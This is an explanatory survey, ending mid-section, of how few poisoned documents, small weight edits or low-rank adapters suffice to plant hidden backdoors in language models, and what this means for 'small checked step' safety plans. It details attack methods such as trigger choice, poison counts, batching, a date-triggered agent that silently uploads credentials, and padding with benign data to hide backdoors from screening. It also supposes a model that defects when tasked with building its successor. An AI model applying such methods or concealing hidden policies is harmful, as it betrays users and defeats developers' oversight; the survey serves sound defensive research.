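# How small a change to a model's weights, training data or outputs can implant a hidden harmful policy

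## What a hidden policy is, and how to measure the size of a change

A hidden policy is a way of behaving that an AI model shows only under certain conditions and that ordinary testing does not reveal. A model with a hidden policy may answer questions, write code and refuse dangerous requests as its developers intended, until some feature of the input makes it do something harmful. Security researchers call a hidden policy a backdoor, or trojan, if someone planted it and tied it to a particular input feature, called the trigger. They have studied backdoors in neural networks since at least 2017, first in image classifiers and then in language models. The size of the change needed to create a backdoor matters in practice because several proposals for keeping AI systems safe rely on limiting how much a model may change at a time.

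A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, arranged in rectangular grids (matrices). The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector), and multiplies these vectors by one matrix after another. The last matrix produces a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers feed in text, compare the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more likely, repeating this billions of times. Fine-tuning does the same with a smaller set of chosen conversations. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights using a score for the whole answer instead of a known next token. Training data therefore affect a user only through the weights, and the weights affect a user only through the output probabilities. Researchers can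 measure how much a model has changed by looking at the data, the weights or the outputs, and these measurements may disagree.

A harmless backdoor will serve to fix the remaining terms. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, taught an open model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They did it by mixing poisoned examples, meaning documents that exist only to teach the switch, into its training text. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the implanter wanted:

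attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the implanted behaviour ÷ all triggered inputs

Clean behaviour is what the model does without the trigger, which here means continuing in English. A near-trigger is an input that resembles the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. Souly and colleagues scored the model on inputs with the trigger, without it, and with a near-trigger. A perfect backdoor scores 100% on all three, because the model switches language whenever the trigger is present and never otherwise. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the trigger a *backdoor pattern* in its glossary. The term covers any insertion or transformation that sets off the behaviour an adversary chose, such as a square of white pixels in an image.

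Near-triggers deserve the extra test because a backdoor that also responds to them is much easier to find by accident. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, had one language model rewrite the weights of three small open models so that a single typographic symbol, in one fixed position, made them label favourable film and business reviews as negative. The first edits leaked to near-triggers, raising the error rate on the worst one by 25 to 55 percentage points. After revision, the leak averaged under 4 points and the attack success rate was 99.2%. The average over seven ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks moved by only 0.07 points. In one set of untriggered reviews, accuracy shifted by only 0.09 points although some 46 of about 4,000 labels had flipped, because flips in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

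### Yardsticks for the size of a change

Write W for a weight matrix before the change and ΔW for what the change adds to it. Write D(s) for the KL divergence on an input s, a measure of how far the new model's output probabilities lie from the old model's:

D(s) = Σ p_old(a) · ln( p_old(a) ÷ p_new(a) ), summed over every possible next token a

D(s) is measured in nats and is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If the old model gives one token a probability close to 1 and the new model gives it 0.001, D(s) is about 6.9 nats.

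The table gives the usual measures of a change's size for one example, a rank-one edit to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. A rank-one edit adds ΔW = αuvᵀ to the matrix, where α is a scaling factor, u is a column vector and vᵀ is a row vector.

| Yardstick | Formula | Reading for the rank-one edit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of poisoned examples | n | 0, since the editor writes to the weights directly |
| Share of poisoned examples | n ÷ N, where N is the size of the training set | 0 |
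| Weights changed | count of non-zero entries in ΔW | up to 16,777,216, the whole matrix |
| Rank | smallest r for which r column-times-row products add up to ΔW | 1 |
| Relative norm change | ‖ΔW‖ ÷ ‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries | as small as the editor likes |
| Bits flipped | count of stored bits that differ before and after | at least one for every stored weight that changes |
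| Average KL divergence | mean of D(s) over typical inputs | depends on which inputs the edit affects, and how often they occur |
| Worst-case KL divergence | largest D(s) over all inputs | depends on the single most affected input |

Two vectors of 4,096 entries each specify this edit, so 8,192 numbers describe a change to 16.8 million weights. The edit has rank one, the smallest rank a nonzero change can have, but it alters every weight in the matrix. The editor can choose its norm, |α|·‖u‖·‖v‖. Suppose a typical entry of W has size 0.02 and the edit shifts every entry by 0.0001, for a relative norm change of 0.5%. An editor could instead put the same total norm into one entry, moving it by about 0.41, some twenty times the size of a typical weight. The two changes have the same rank and relative norm, even though the second alters only one weight.

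Measures of size disagree just as much on real edits. In one run by Liu and colleagues, the editor changed 22.47 million entries of a matrix, with a relative norm change of 0.54%. In another, on a different model, it changed 6,144 of 1.24 billion weights and left the rest bit-for-bit identical. Both backdoors worked on more than 99% of triggered reviews. A monitor that counted changed weights would rate the first edit more than 3,000 times larger than the second.

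Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter, which is built from thin matrices. An adapter of rank r for a matrix with m rows and k columns has r(m + k) numbers, so a rank-8 adapter for the matrix above has 65,536. This kind of fine-tuning takes few resources, and a low-rank change can still have a large effect.

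Changes measured in bits or training examples are also hard to compare. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping one bit can turn a weight of 0.01 into about 655 or change it by less than 0.1%, depending on the bit's position. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor during pretraining made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest. A limit on the share of suspect data would treat those two cases very differently, while a limit on the number of documents would treat them the same.

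Measuring the change in a model's outputs seems a natural alternative to measuring the change in its weights, since outputs are what users see. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a short history of training objectives, traces the switch from weights to outputs back to the natural policy gradient of 2001, which was motivated by the fact that a small step in the weights can have an arbitrarily large effect on what a model does. KL divergence, an output measure, can be bounded in two ways that can differ enormously. An average bound limits the mean change over typical inputs, while a worst-case bound limits the change on every input. If a trigger appears in one input in a million, the average includes only a millionth of the divergence it causes.

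### The argument for small, checked steps

A per-update bound limits how much a model may change, by any of these measures, in one round of training or editing. *SAHOO* (2026), a scheme for systems that improve themselves, sets a similar limit by requiring a "Goal Drift Index" to stay below a learned threshold throughout the improvement cycles. Some bounds measure change from the version just before the update, while others measure it from a fixed earlier version, called a reference model. The choice matters over many updates, because a hundred steps of 0.5% in relative norm can add up to 50% if they all point in the same direction.

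Training practice got to this idea first, and for reasons that had little to do with safety. A gradient carries information only about the immediate neighbourhood of the current weights, so a long step is a step into the unknown. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, turned the intuition into a theorem about reinforcement learning:

true reward of new policy ≥ reward estimated from the old policy − C × worst-case KL divergence

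A policy is the rule by which the system picks actions, and C is a constant that depends on the task. If every update maximises the right-hand side, the true reward can never fall. The proof uses the worst-case divergence. Computing a separate constraint for every possible situation was impractical, so Schulman and colleagues used the average divergence in the working algorithm and found that it performed about as well. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, where nobody was trying to hide a bad action in a rare state.

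Later work brought this reasoning closer to safety. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) aimed to keep every intermediate policy within set constraints while improving its reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) covers cases where developers can only score a stand-in for what they want. It derives a guaranteed minimum gain in the true reward when training also penalises distance from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chatbots, already includes such a penalty in the form of KL divergence. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes a region around the current weights in which every model meets a chosen specification, then pulls any proposed update back into that region. The guarantee holds whatever algorithm or data produced the update, even malicious data, but the specification is an average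 over a distribution of inputs.

Writers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, have applied the argument across generations of models. An early example is Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible system is, roughly, one that helps people correct it and stay in control. Christiano argues that such a system will want its successors to be corrigible too, even if it understands human preferences imperfectly. A range of starting points would then lead to the same acceptable outcome, and small errors along the way would tend to be corrected. In 2025 the safety researcher Josh Clymer defended a related plan against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a persistent critic of such schemes, in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. Clymer imagines an AI that faithfully does three months of an expert's work and builds one that does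 six months' worth, which builds one that does twelve, and so on. Each AI faces only a small shift from what it already knows, so trust can extend to later systems even after humans no longer control them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues much the same in the debate *Will we get alignment by default*, with each generation of models helping to align the next.

These arguments are stronger together. Developers can start with a model they have good reason to trust and change it so little that almost everything they learned about it still holds for the new one. They then have only a small difference to examine, and the old model can help because it is trustworthy and nearly as capable as the new one. They discard or repair whatever looks wrong, then repeat the process. If Christiano is right about the ravine, small errors shrink between rounds instead of accumulating. Developers never have to get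 a vastly more capable system right in one attempt, or predict the behavior of models very different from any they have tested.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, base Google DeepMind's safety plan on a milder premise they call approximate continuity, which is that general capabilities will not jump when computing power and research effort grow gradually. This lets developers test their methods as capabilities grow. But the premise is only about capabilities, and does not imply that two models with nearly equal weights, or nearly equal average outputs, behave alike on every input.

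The checks also have to be very good. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) models a gate that accepts or rejects each change to a system's weights. Unsafe changes accumulate unless the gate's error rates shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. At a constant 1% error rate, the gate accepts an average of one in every hundred unsafe proposals. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a sequence of accepted updates can raise the measured score in every round while the true score falls. A system that revises its own improvement procedure may also relax the acceptance criteria, so the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends rechecking old guarantees after each revision.

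For hidden policies, the argument depends on what "little" means. A change that is small by whatever measure the bound uses must either change behaviour only slightly wherever behaviour matters or be caught by the check. Random drift probably meets this condition most of the time, but someone searching for the worst change within the limit can use the whole allowance on one rare input, and a check that never tries that input will pass the result. Christiano grants that some "small" perturbations would make a system stop being corrigible, and leaves designers to keep likely successors away from them. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a reply from December 2025, rejects the ravine picture itself.

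### Three origins

An outsider can poison the training data. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples, for instance by altering public web pages or infiltrating the contractors who supply fine-tuning data. This attacker doesn't edit the weights directly and has little control over how far they move, so it makes sense to measure the change by the number and share of poisoned examples.

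An insider can edit the weights. The insider may be an employee with write access, or someone further down the supply chain who tampers with a model file before others download it. The sentiment-flipping edits of Liu and colleagues are an example of such edits. The editor chooses how to change each weight and can make the overall change look small by whatever measure the defender uses.

Ordinary training can also go wrong without an attacker. Shah and colleagues reserve "misalignment" for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Clymer's example is a model that reasons it will do its six-month tasks safely and defect once it has the job of creating its successor. Nobody planted that policy, so it is not a backdoor as defined above. A situation triggers it rather than a string of characters. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*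 (2026) points to findings that even seemingly benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety behaviour.

Nearly all the evidence on how small a change can be comes from experiments with poisoned data and deliberate edits, partly because an experimenter who plants a backdoor knows the trigger and can measure the attack success rate. A policy that nobody planted has no known trigger to test. These experiments establish that models with hidden policies exist very close to clean ones. They provide much less evidence of how often ordinary training would produce such a model, because it does not aim for one as an attacker does. A bound on size alone does not account for that difference, because it permits the same steps whether they come from an attacker or an ordinary training run.

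## 250 documents in pretraining data

An attacker who plants text on the public web cannot know how much other text a developer will train on. Early studies of pretraining attacks avoided this problem by assuming that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker 0.1% of the training set and planted several backdoors, including one that made a model answer in gibberish and one that made it repeat the user's prompt. They trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. In practice, developers train larger models on more text, so the attacker needs more poisoned documents to keep the same share. If attacks did require a fixed share, the largest models would be the safest, because hardly anyone could plant enough documents to reach 0.1%.

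Souly and colleagues tested that assumption in October 2025 by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 study of how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model size and data, with 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and repeated each setup with three random seeds, for 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

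The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. It is a dull payload, but researchers can measure it on a model fresh from pretraining, whereas a backdoor that inserts flaws into code, for example, shows up reliably only after fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues measured it by perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it) ), summed over the T tokens of a text

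Each model continued 300 held-out excerpts, once with the trigger and once without, and a rise in perplexity of more than 50 counted as a successful attack. Perplexity is low for coherent text and very high for random tokens. A model that chose evenly among 50 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 50.

At all four model sizes, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250. Curves published by Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, show that 250 documents raised perplexity by 400 to 500 in the 7B and 13B models. Perplexity rose last and least in the 600M model, by about 240, even though that model had the least clean text to dilute the poison. With 500 documents, perplexity rose together in all four models and finished roughly 355 to 460 above normal. The sizes therefore agreed less closely at 250 documents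 than at 500, but the differences don't suggest that extra clean data protected the larger models.

The tiny share mentioned earlier for the largest model follows from the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016% of the training data

The table repeats the calculation for each model size at 20 tokens per weight. The last column shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to reach the older figure of 0.1%.

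| Model | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

If a developer capped text from untrusted sources at 0.001% of the training set, the 600M model's training set could include about 70 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed. The same cap would allow about 1,500 for the 13B model, six times the 250 that worked.

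### Why the count matters

The timing of the attacks is good evidence that their success depends on the number of poisoned documents the model has seen. In the 7B and 13B models, perplexity after the trigger began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which probably explains why 100 in total were not quite enough. A run with 500 poisoned documents reaches its 125th a quarter of the way through training, while a run with 250 reaches it halfway through, after twice as much clean text. The backdoor still appears at about the same count in both runs.

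Part of the reason is presumably that clean text contains few or no examples of what should follow the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution by clean text. Model size and data grow together in most of their runs, so those runs cannot separate the two effects. The runs on half and double the usual data vary only the amount of clean text, and the jump still came at roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

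Pretraining from scratch takes too much compute to test many data mixtures, so for the English-to-German backdoor described earlier, Souly and colleagues resumed training the open 6.9B Pythia model from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

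These runs also showed an exception. Developers process training examples in batches, 1,024 at a time for Pythia, and adjust the weights once per batch. Souly and colleagues filled 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch with poisoned examples, and inserted such batches at every step, every second step or every fifth. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference, but the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them. The researchers hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. About 1,000 poisoned examples are enough for ten such steps if they make up 10% of each poisoned batch, but only two if they make up 50%.

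If the hypothesis is right, the number of documents is a stand-in for the number of steps. It would be a good one in a real attack, since 250 documents scattered over a whole pretraining run will rarely share a batch. Souly and colleagues left the question open, but another of their tests loosely fits the hypothesis. They took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into training and trained each on batches made entirely of poison, at the same learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights). All three had a strong backdoor after four batches, although the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first. Four full batches hold about 4,100 examples, so packing the poison together is inefficient for an attacker with few documents.

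### Clean text that comes afterwards

Clean data weakened the backdoor when it came after the poison, but made little difference when mixed in with it. Souly and colleagues continued training several fully backdoored Pythia models on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. Attack success fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been arranged. One model's attack success fell faster than another's at first but was higher by 3,000 steps, so a single half-life would not describe the decay. Souly and colleagues compared only three arrangements and drew no general rule from them.

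In a separate run that also tracked near-triggers, five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training produced a backdoor that sometimes responded to the wrong string. Further clean training soon corrected this, while attack success fell only roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly. For a while, clean training therefore made the backdoor weaker but also harder to trigger by accident. In the 72 main runs, new poisoned documents kept appearing until the end of training, so an attacker whose documents all appeared early might do worse than those runs suggest.

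### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then tested a more dangerous backdoor in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger. It behaved properly on every test input without a trigger and on 93% of near-triggers.

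The researchers found a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public service. For language switching, attack success passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The number needed barely changed as clean data grew, but it did depend on other settings. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number needed in a 1,000-example dataset rose from 20 to 90.

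They also searched for a formula to summarise these runs. For GPT-3.5-turbo it was

attack success rate = (2 ÷ n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Solving for β shows that the number needed for a given success rate grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is about as slowly as anything grows in practice. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds about five poisoned examples to the requirement. The matching formula for the Pythia runs does not contain n at all. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so the double logarithm is better read as a description of the range they tested than as a law to extend to trillions of tokens.

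*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), however, cites an earlier study of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a universal backdoor.

### Larger models and harder payloads

The pretraining result has three obvious limits, all of which Souly and colleagues acknowledge. The payloads were gibberish and a change of language. The largest model had 13 billion weights, far below frontier size. And nobody put the 72 models through the realistic post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant. (A small simulated version on other models nearly removed the language-switching backdoor.)

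*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of open French-English models, describes planting harmless language-switching triggers in models with 1.5B, 8B and 24B weights, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The smallest model switched language on about 90% of triggered texts and the largest on about 99%. The developers used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, about a hundred times more than 250, and tested no smaller number. The experiment therefore shows that a simple backdoor can be implanted among trillions of clean tokens, but not whether 250 documents would be enough.

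The most serious challenge to the number 250 came in October 2026, from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent, a model that operates a computer by typing commands, run an attacker's code. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put each model through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. Even by this generous measure, the success rate with 250 poisoned documents was 0% at all three model sizes tested (0.6B, 1.7B and 4B), and with 2,500 it was at most 1.4%.

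Their results at 50,000 documents come closest to testing whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. With a rare string as the trigger, the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models scored 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, on training sets of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens respectively. Success varied even though the count was fixed, but it did not follow the share either, since the smallest model had the highest share of poison and the lowest score. Each figure comes from a single run, and scores can vary widely between runs. At a 0.1% share, three runs of the 4B model that differed only in random seed scored between 3.8% and 20%.

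Larger models were again easier to poison: with everyday text as the trigger and a 0.1% share of poisoned data, average success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens in that comparison, so each model saw the same number of poisoned documents, roughly half a million. Their work shows that the number needed depends heavily on the payload and on the training that follows. It doesn't show that the number for a given payload grows in proportion to clean data, as the older view required. The number needed to poison agents may still be constant, though far higher.

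Anthropic gives a different reason for not overstating the number's importance. It argues that attackers have mostly struggled to get any text into a training set, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. It also considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker must choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. That helps only if the inspection can find a few hundred documents among many millions.

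### When clean data helps the attacker

Souly and colleagues found that clean data, once thought to protect against backdoors, makes almost no difference. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues found cases where it makes a backdoor stronger. They told a model to answer only in German, had it write lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned a particular name, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists. The lists contained no German, and the copy still answered in English. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists that lacked the name, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned it and to none that didn't. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

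Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, and the model has no way to tell which of them goes with German. Clean examples of the same task, without the name, settle the question. They express this in a simple regression model, in which the fraction L of the trait that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 ÷ ( 1 + c/p + c/(a + q·m) )

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L of about 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises it to 76%. L cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 + c/p) however much clean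 data is added, and this ceiling depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

Dilution did eventually make the attack less effective. With 100,000 clean examples, the larger of their two models needed about 500 poisoned ones, and success dropped once a batch held fewer than one poisoned example on average. The pretraining attacks of Souly and colleagues worked with a far smaller share of poison. This may be because a document full of gibberish displays the behaviour openly, while a list of numbers carries only a faint trace of it. The 5,000 lists would have passed a trial run on their own, which is a problem for anyone screening data.

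The poisoned share of the data does matter for damage that isn't tied to a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of the pretraining data and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately C × ε^a, a power law in the poisoned share ε, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that planted public comments shifted a small model's preferences by 3 percentage points at 0.001% of tokens and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. These results don't contradict the 250-document finding, because they don't concern backdoors. They do suggest that ordinary quality tests are a poor way to detect a backdoor. A simple backdoor may need no more documents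 as training sets grow, and the same number of documents then makes up a smaller share of the data and does less general damage.

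## How many examples fine-tuning needs, and what theory says about the minimum

The fine-tuning backdoors described so far, which switched a model's language or stopped it refusing, took between 20 and about 100 poisoned examples. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues tried a harder task in *SilentCall* (September 2026). They wanted an agent that issues tool calls, which are commands that other software carries out, to work as usual until the system date read 2026. From then on, it was to continue its normal work but also upload the user's credentials without mentioning it.

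Pallakonda and colleagues started from about 9,500 synthetic conversations in which an assistant solves software problems, and made a benign and a poisoned copy of each. The benign copy had a date between 2018 and 2025. The poisoned copy differed only in having a 2026 date, which served as the trigger, and one extra tool call, an upload. The assistant's replies came from the original conversation, so they never mentioned the upload. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 3,181 pairs with LoRA and kept the rest for testing. The fine-tuned models made the upload on 99.6% and 99.7% of triggered requests and on 0.3% and 0.6% of ordinary ones, and none of their replies mentioned it. When the same upload appeared in the original models' context, over 90% of replies mentioned it. Training on the examples was enough to teach the models not to mention the upload, with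 no reward for secrecy.

### The installation sweep

Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of Qwen3-4B, each on 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They counted a run as successful if the model made the upload on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when almost half of the data was poisoned. Success became common with about 1,000 or more.

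They conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, partly because success did not rise steadily with the share. When poison made up 25–35% of the data, 22 of 48 runs succeeded, but only 6 of 17 did at 35–45%. With so few runs, that dip could be chance. The floor at 750 poisoned examples is better evidence, though the sweep covered a narrow range of benign data. No run had more than 3,181 benign examples, so 750 poisoned ones always made up at least 19% of the training set. Whether 1,000 would be enough among 100,000 benign examples remains an open question, though far fewer were enough for simpler backdoors.

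Even above the minimum of 750 poisoned examples, success depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples differed only in their seed, and their attack success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, and the run that reached 88.6% had a slightly lower loss than one that reached 99.6%, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell a working backdoor from a failed one. The attack never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but an attacker could not rely on that number being enough, since two of these four runs fell short of 90% success with well over twice as many. Pallakonda and colleagues give no success probability for any single combination, because two successes in four runs could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

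### Benign examples keep the backdoor hidden

More benign data had a different effect, making successful models less likely to upload credentials on ordinary requests. Among successful runs in which poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of 36 models uploaded credentials on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 where poisoned examples were in the majority. The median successful model uploaded credentials on 94% of ordinary requests, whatever the date, with 795 benign examples, 13% with 1,591 and 0.3% with 3,181.

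A likely reason is that only the benign examples teach the model that the upload depends on the date. If they are scarce, a model can fit most of its training data by uploading every time. Clarke and colleagues found something similar in their number-list experiments, where clean examples of the same task helped tie the hidden trait to its trigger. An attacker using this method needs enough poisoned examples to teach the upload, but not so many that the benign ones can't restrict it to the right dates. A defender who adds ordinary examples of the same task to dilute a suspect dataset may make the backdoor harder to notice.

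### A KL penalty with a backdoored reference

Pallakonda and colleagues then trained their backdoored models with reinforcement learning, as a determined attacker might. They rewarded good tool calls in general, exactly one upload on triggered requests, and no uploads on ordinary requests. One version added a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Attack success rose by only one or two prompts out of 1,000. For the 4B model it went from 99.6% to 99.7%, with or without the penalty. For the 8B model it went from 99.7% to 99.9% with the penalty and to 99.8% without it.

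If anything, the KL penalty protected the backdoor, because the reference model was itself backdoored. Before the reinforcement learning began, Pallakonda and colleagues merged the backdoored adapters into the original weights and used the result as the reference. That reference already made the upload on almost every triggered request, so a model that stopped doing so would have incurred a larger penalty. The result is therefore not evidence that KL penalties fail to stop backdoors. Pallakonda and colleagues did not run the same training with the clean Qwen3 models as the reference, so it remains unknown whether a penalty of that size would have kept the backdoor out. Any bound on change from the previous version also keeps the new model close to whatever hidden policy the previous one had, as these results illustrate.

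### When one example is enough

Experiments like these show how many examples were enough in one setup. Theorists have looked for the minimum, which is one for some simple models. Earlier proofs assumed that the attacker knew all the training data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) removed that assumption.

Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which gives each input x a score f·x and answers "+1" if the score is zero or more and "−1" otherwise. Training chooses the weights f that minimise

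½‖f‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y(f·x)), summed over the training examples

Here y is the correct answer for x, and C sets how much fitting the data counts against keeping the weights small. The attacker knows C, the number n of clean examples, the length R of the longest possible clean input, and a bound B on the size of the scores. The attacker picks a random direction and adds one example of length r in that direction, labelled +1. Let τ be a number larger than the cosine of the angle between that direction and any clean input, ignoring sign. If

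r > ½ ( nτR + √( n²τ²R² + 4/C ) )

then with high probability the trained classifier answers +1 on every clean input to which the attacker adds B times the poisoned example.

The reason is easiest to see where clean data leave a direction completely unused, as when one pixel is black in every image. Take two features, the second of which is always 0 in clean data, and let C = 1. The attacker adds the point (0, 2) with the label +1. Because no example uses both features, the training objective splits into two separate problems. The clean examples determine the first weight exactly as they would have without the poison. The poisoned example alone determines the second weight, f₂, by minimising

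½f₂² + max(0, 1 − 2f₂)

The minimum is at f₂ = 0.5. On clean inputs this weight multiplies zero, so every clean score stays the same. Suppose clean scores never fall below −3. Adding three times the poisoned point, (0, 6), to an input raises its score by 3, so an input that scored −2.5 now scores 0.5 and gets the attacker's answer. Adding a million more clean examples would leave f₂ at 0.5, because their number doesn't enter the calculation. A test that compared the two classifiers on any number of clean inputs would find no difference between them. Peinemann and colleagues prove that this holds for any linear model with an unused direction.

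Real data rarely leave a direction entirely free, so the poisoned example has to be longer. With 1,000 clean examples and τ = 0.1, the formula requires one about 100 times as long as the longest clean example. In experiments on datasets of spam, animal and vehicle photographs, and voice recordings from Parkinson's patients, a poisoned example no longer than the longest clean one was enough, although the trigger for the photographs still had to be about four times that length. In the classification tasks, the model gave the attacker's answer for every test input with the trigger. Peinemann and colleagues don't claim that such an example would escape a filter for unusual data.

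Their theorem for neural networks needs more assumptions. The network must use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and must have no bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer. Its layers must be very wide and stay near their random starting weights during training, which the theorem treats as a continuous process instead of a series of steps. The attacker also needs a bound L on how fast the output changes near the poisoned example p. Without bias terms, doubling an input doubles the output, so a trigger of strength α gives

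f(x + αp) = α × f(p + x/α) ≥ α × f(p) − L‖x‖

The network has learned to give p a positive output, so a large enough α makes the first term outweigh the second, in effect overriding the rest of the input. An attacker can't do this to a language model in the same way, because its triggers consist of tokens, which can't be scaled up. For regression, where the attacker wants a particular number instead of a sign, the proof also requires access to the trained model's predictions.

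Two later papers describe the trade-off between the number of poisoned examples and their strength. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied linear models with comparable numbers of features and examples. They proved that, for one standard loss function, a trigger works best in the direction in which clean data vary least, which extends the idea of an unused direction to data without one. They also found that strengthening the trigger in training helps only up to a point if the trigger used later has a fixed size. In the example above, a poisoned point of length 2 produced a weight of 0.5, but one of length 20 would need a weight of only 0.05 to get the same score, so a trigger of ordinary size would then hardly move the result. Peinemann and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the attacker make the trigger as large as they like.

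In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a single artificial neuron trained on two clusters of points, some of them poisoned. If the neuron can only combine the features it starts with, the trigger strength needed grows as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned share of one class. If it can also learn a new feature, as real networks do, the strength needed grows only as π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth then requires a trigger about three times as strong, rather than ten times. They offer this as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining, but it is only a partial explanation. Between the smallest and largest models in those experiments, 250 documents' share of the training data fell about 22-fold, which by the formula would require a trigger roughly twice as strong, yet the experiments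 used the same short string throughout.

### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

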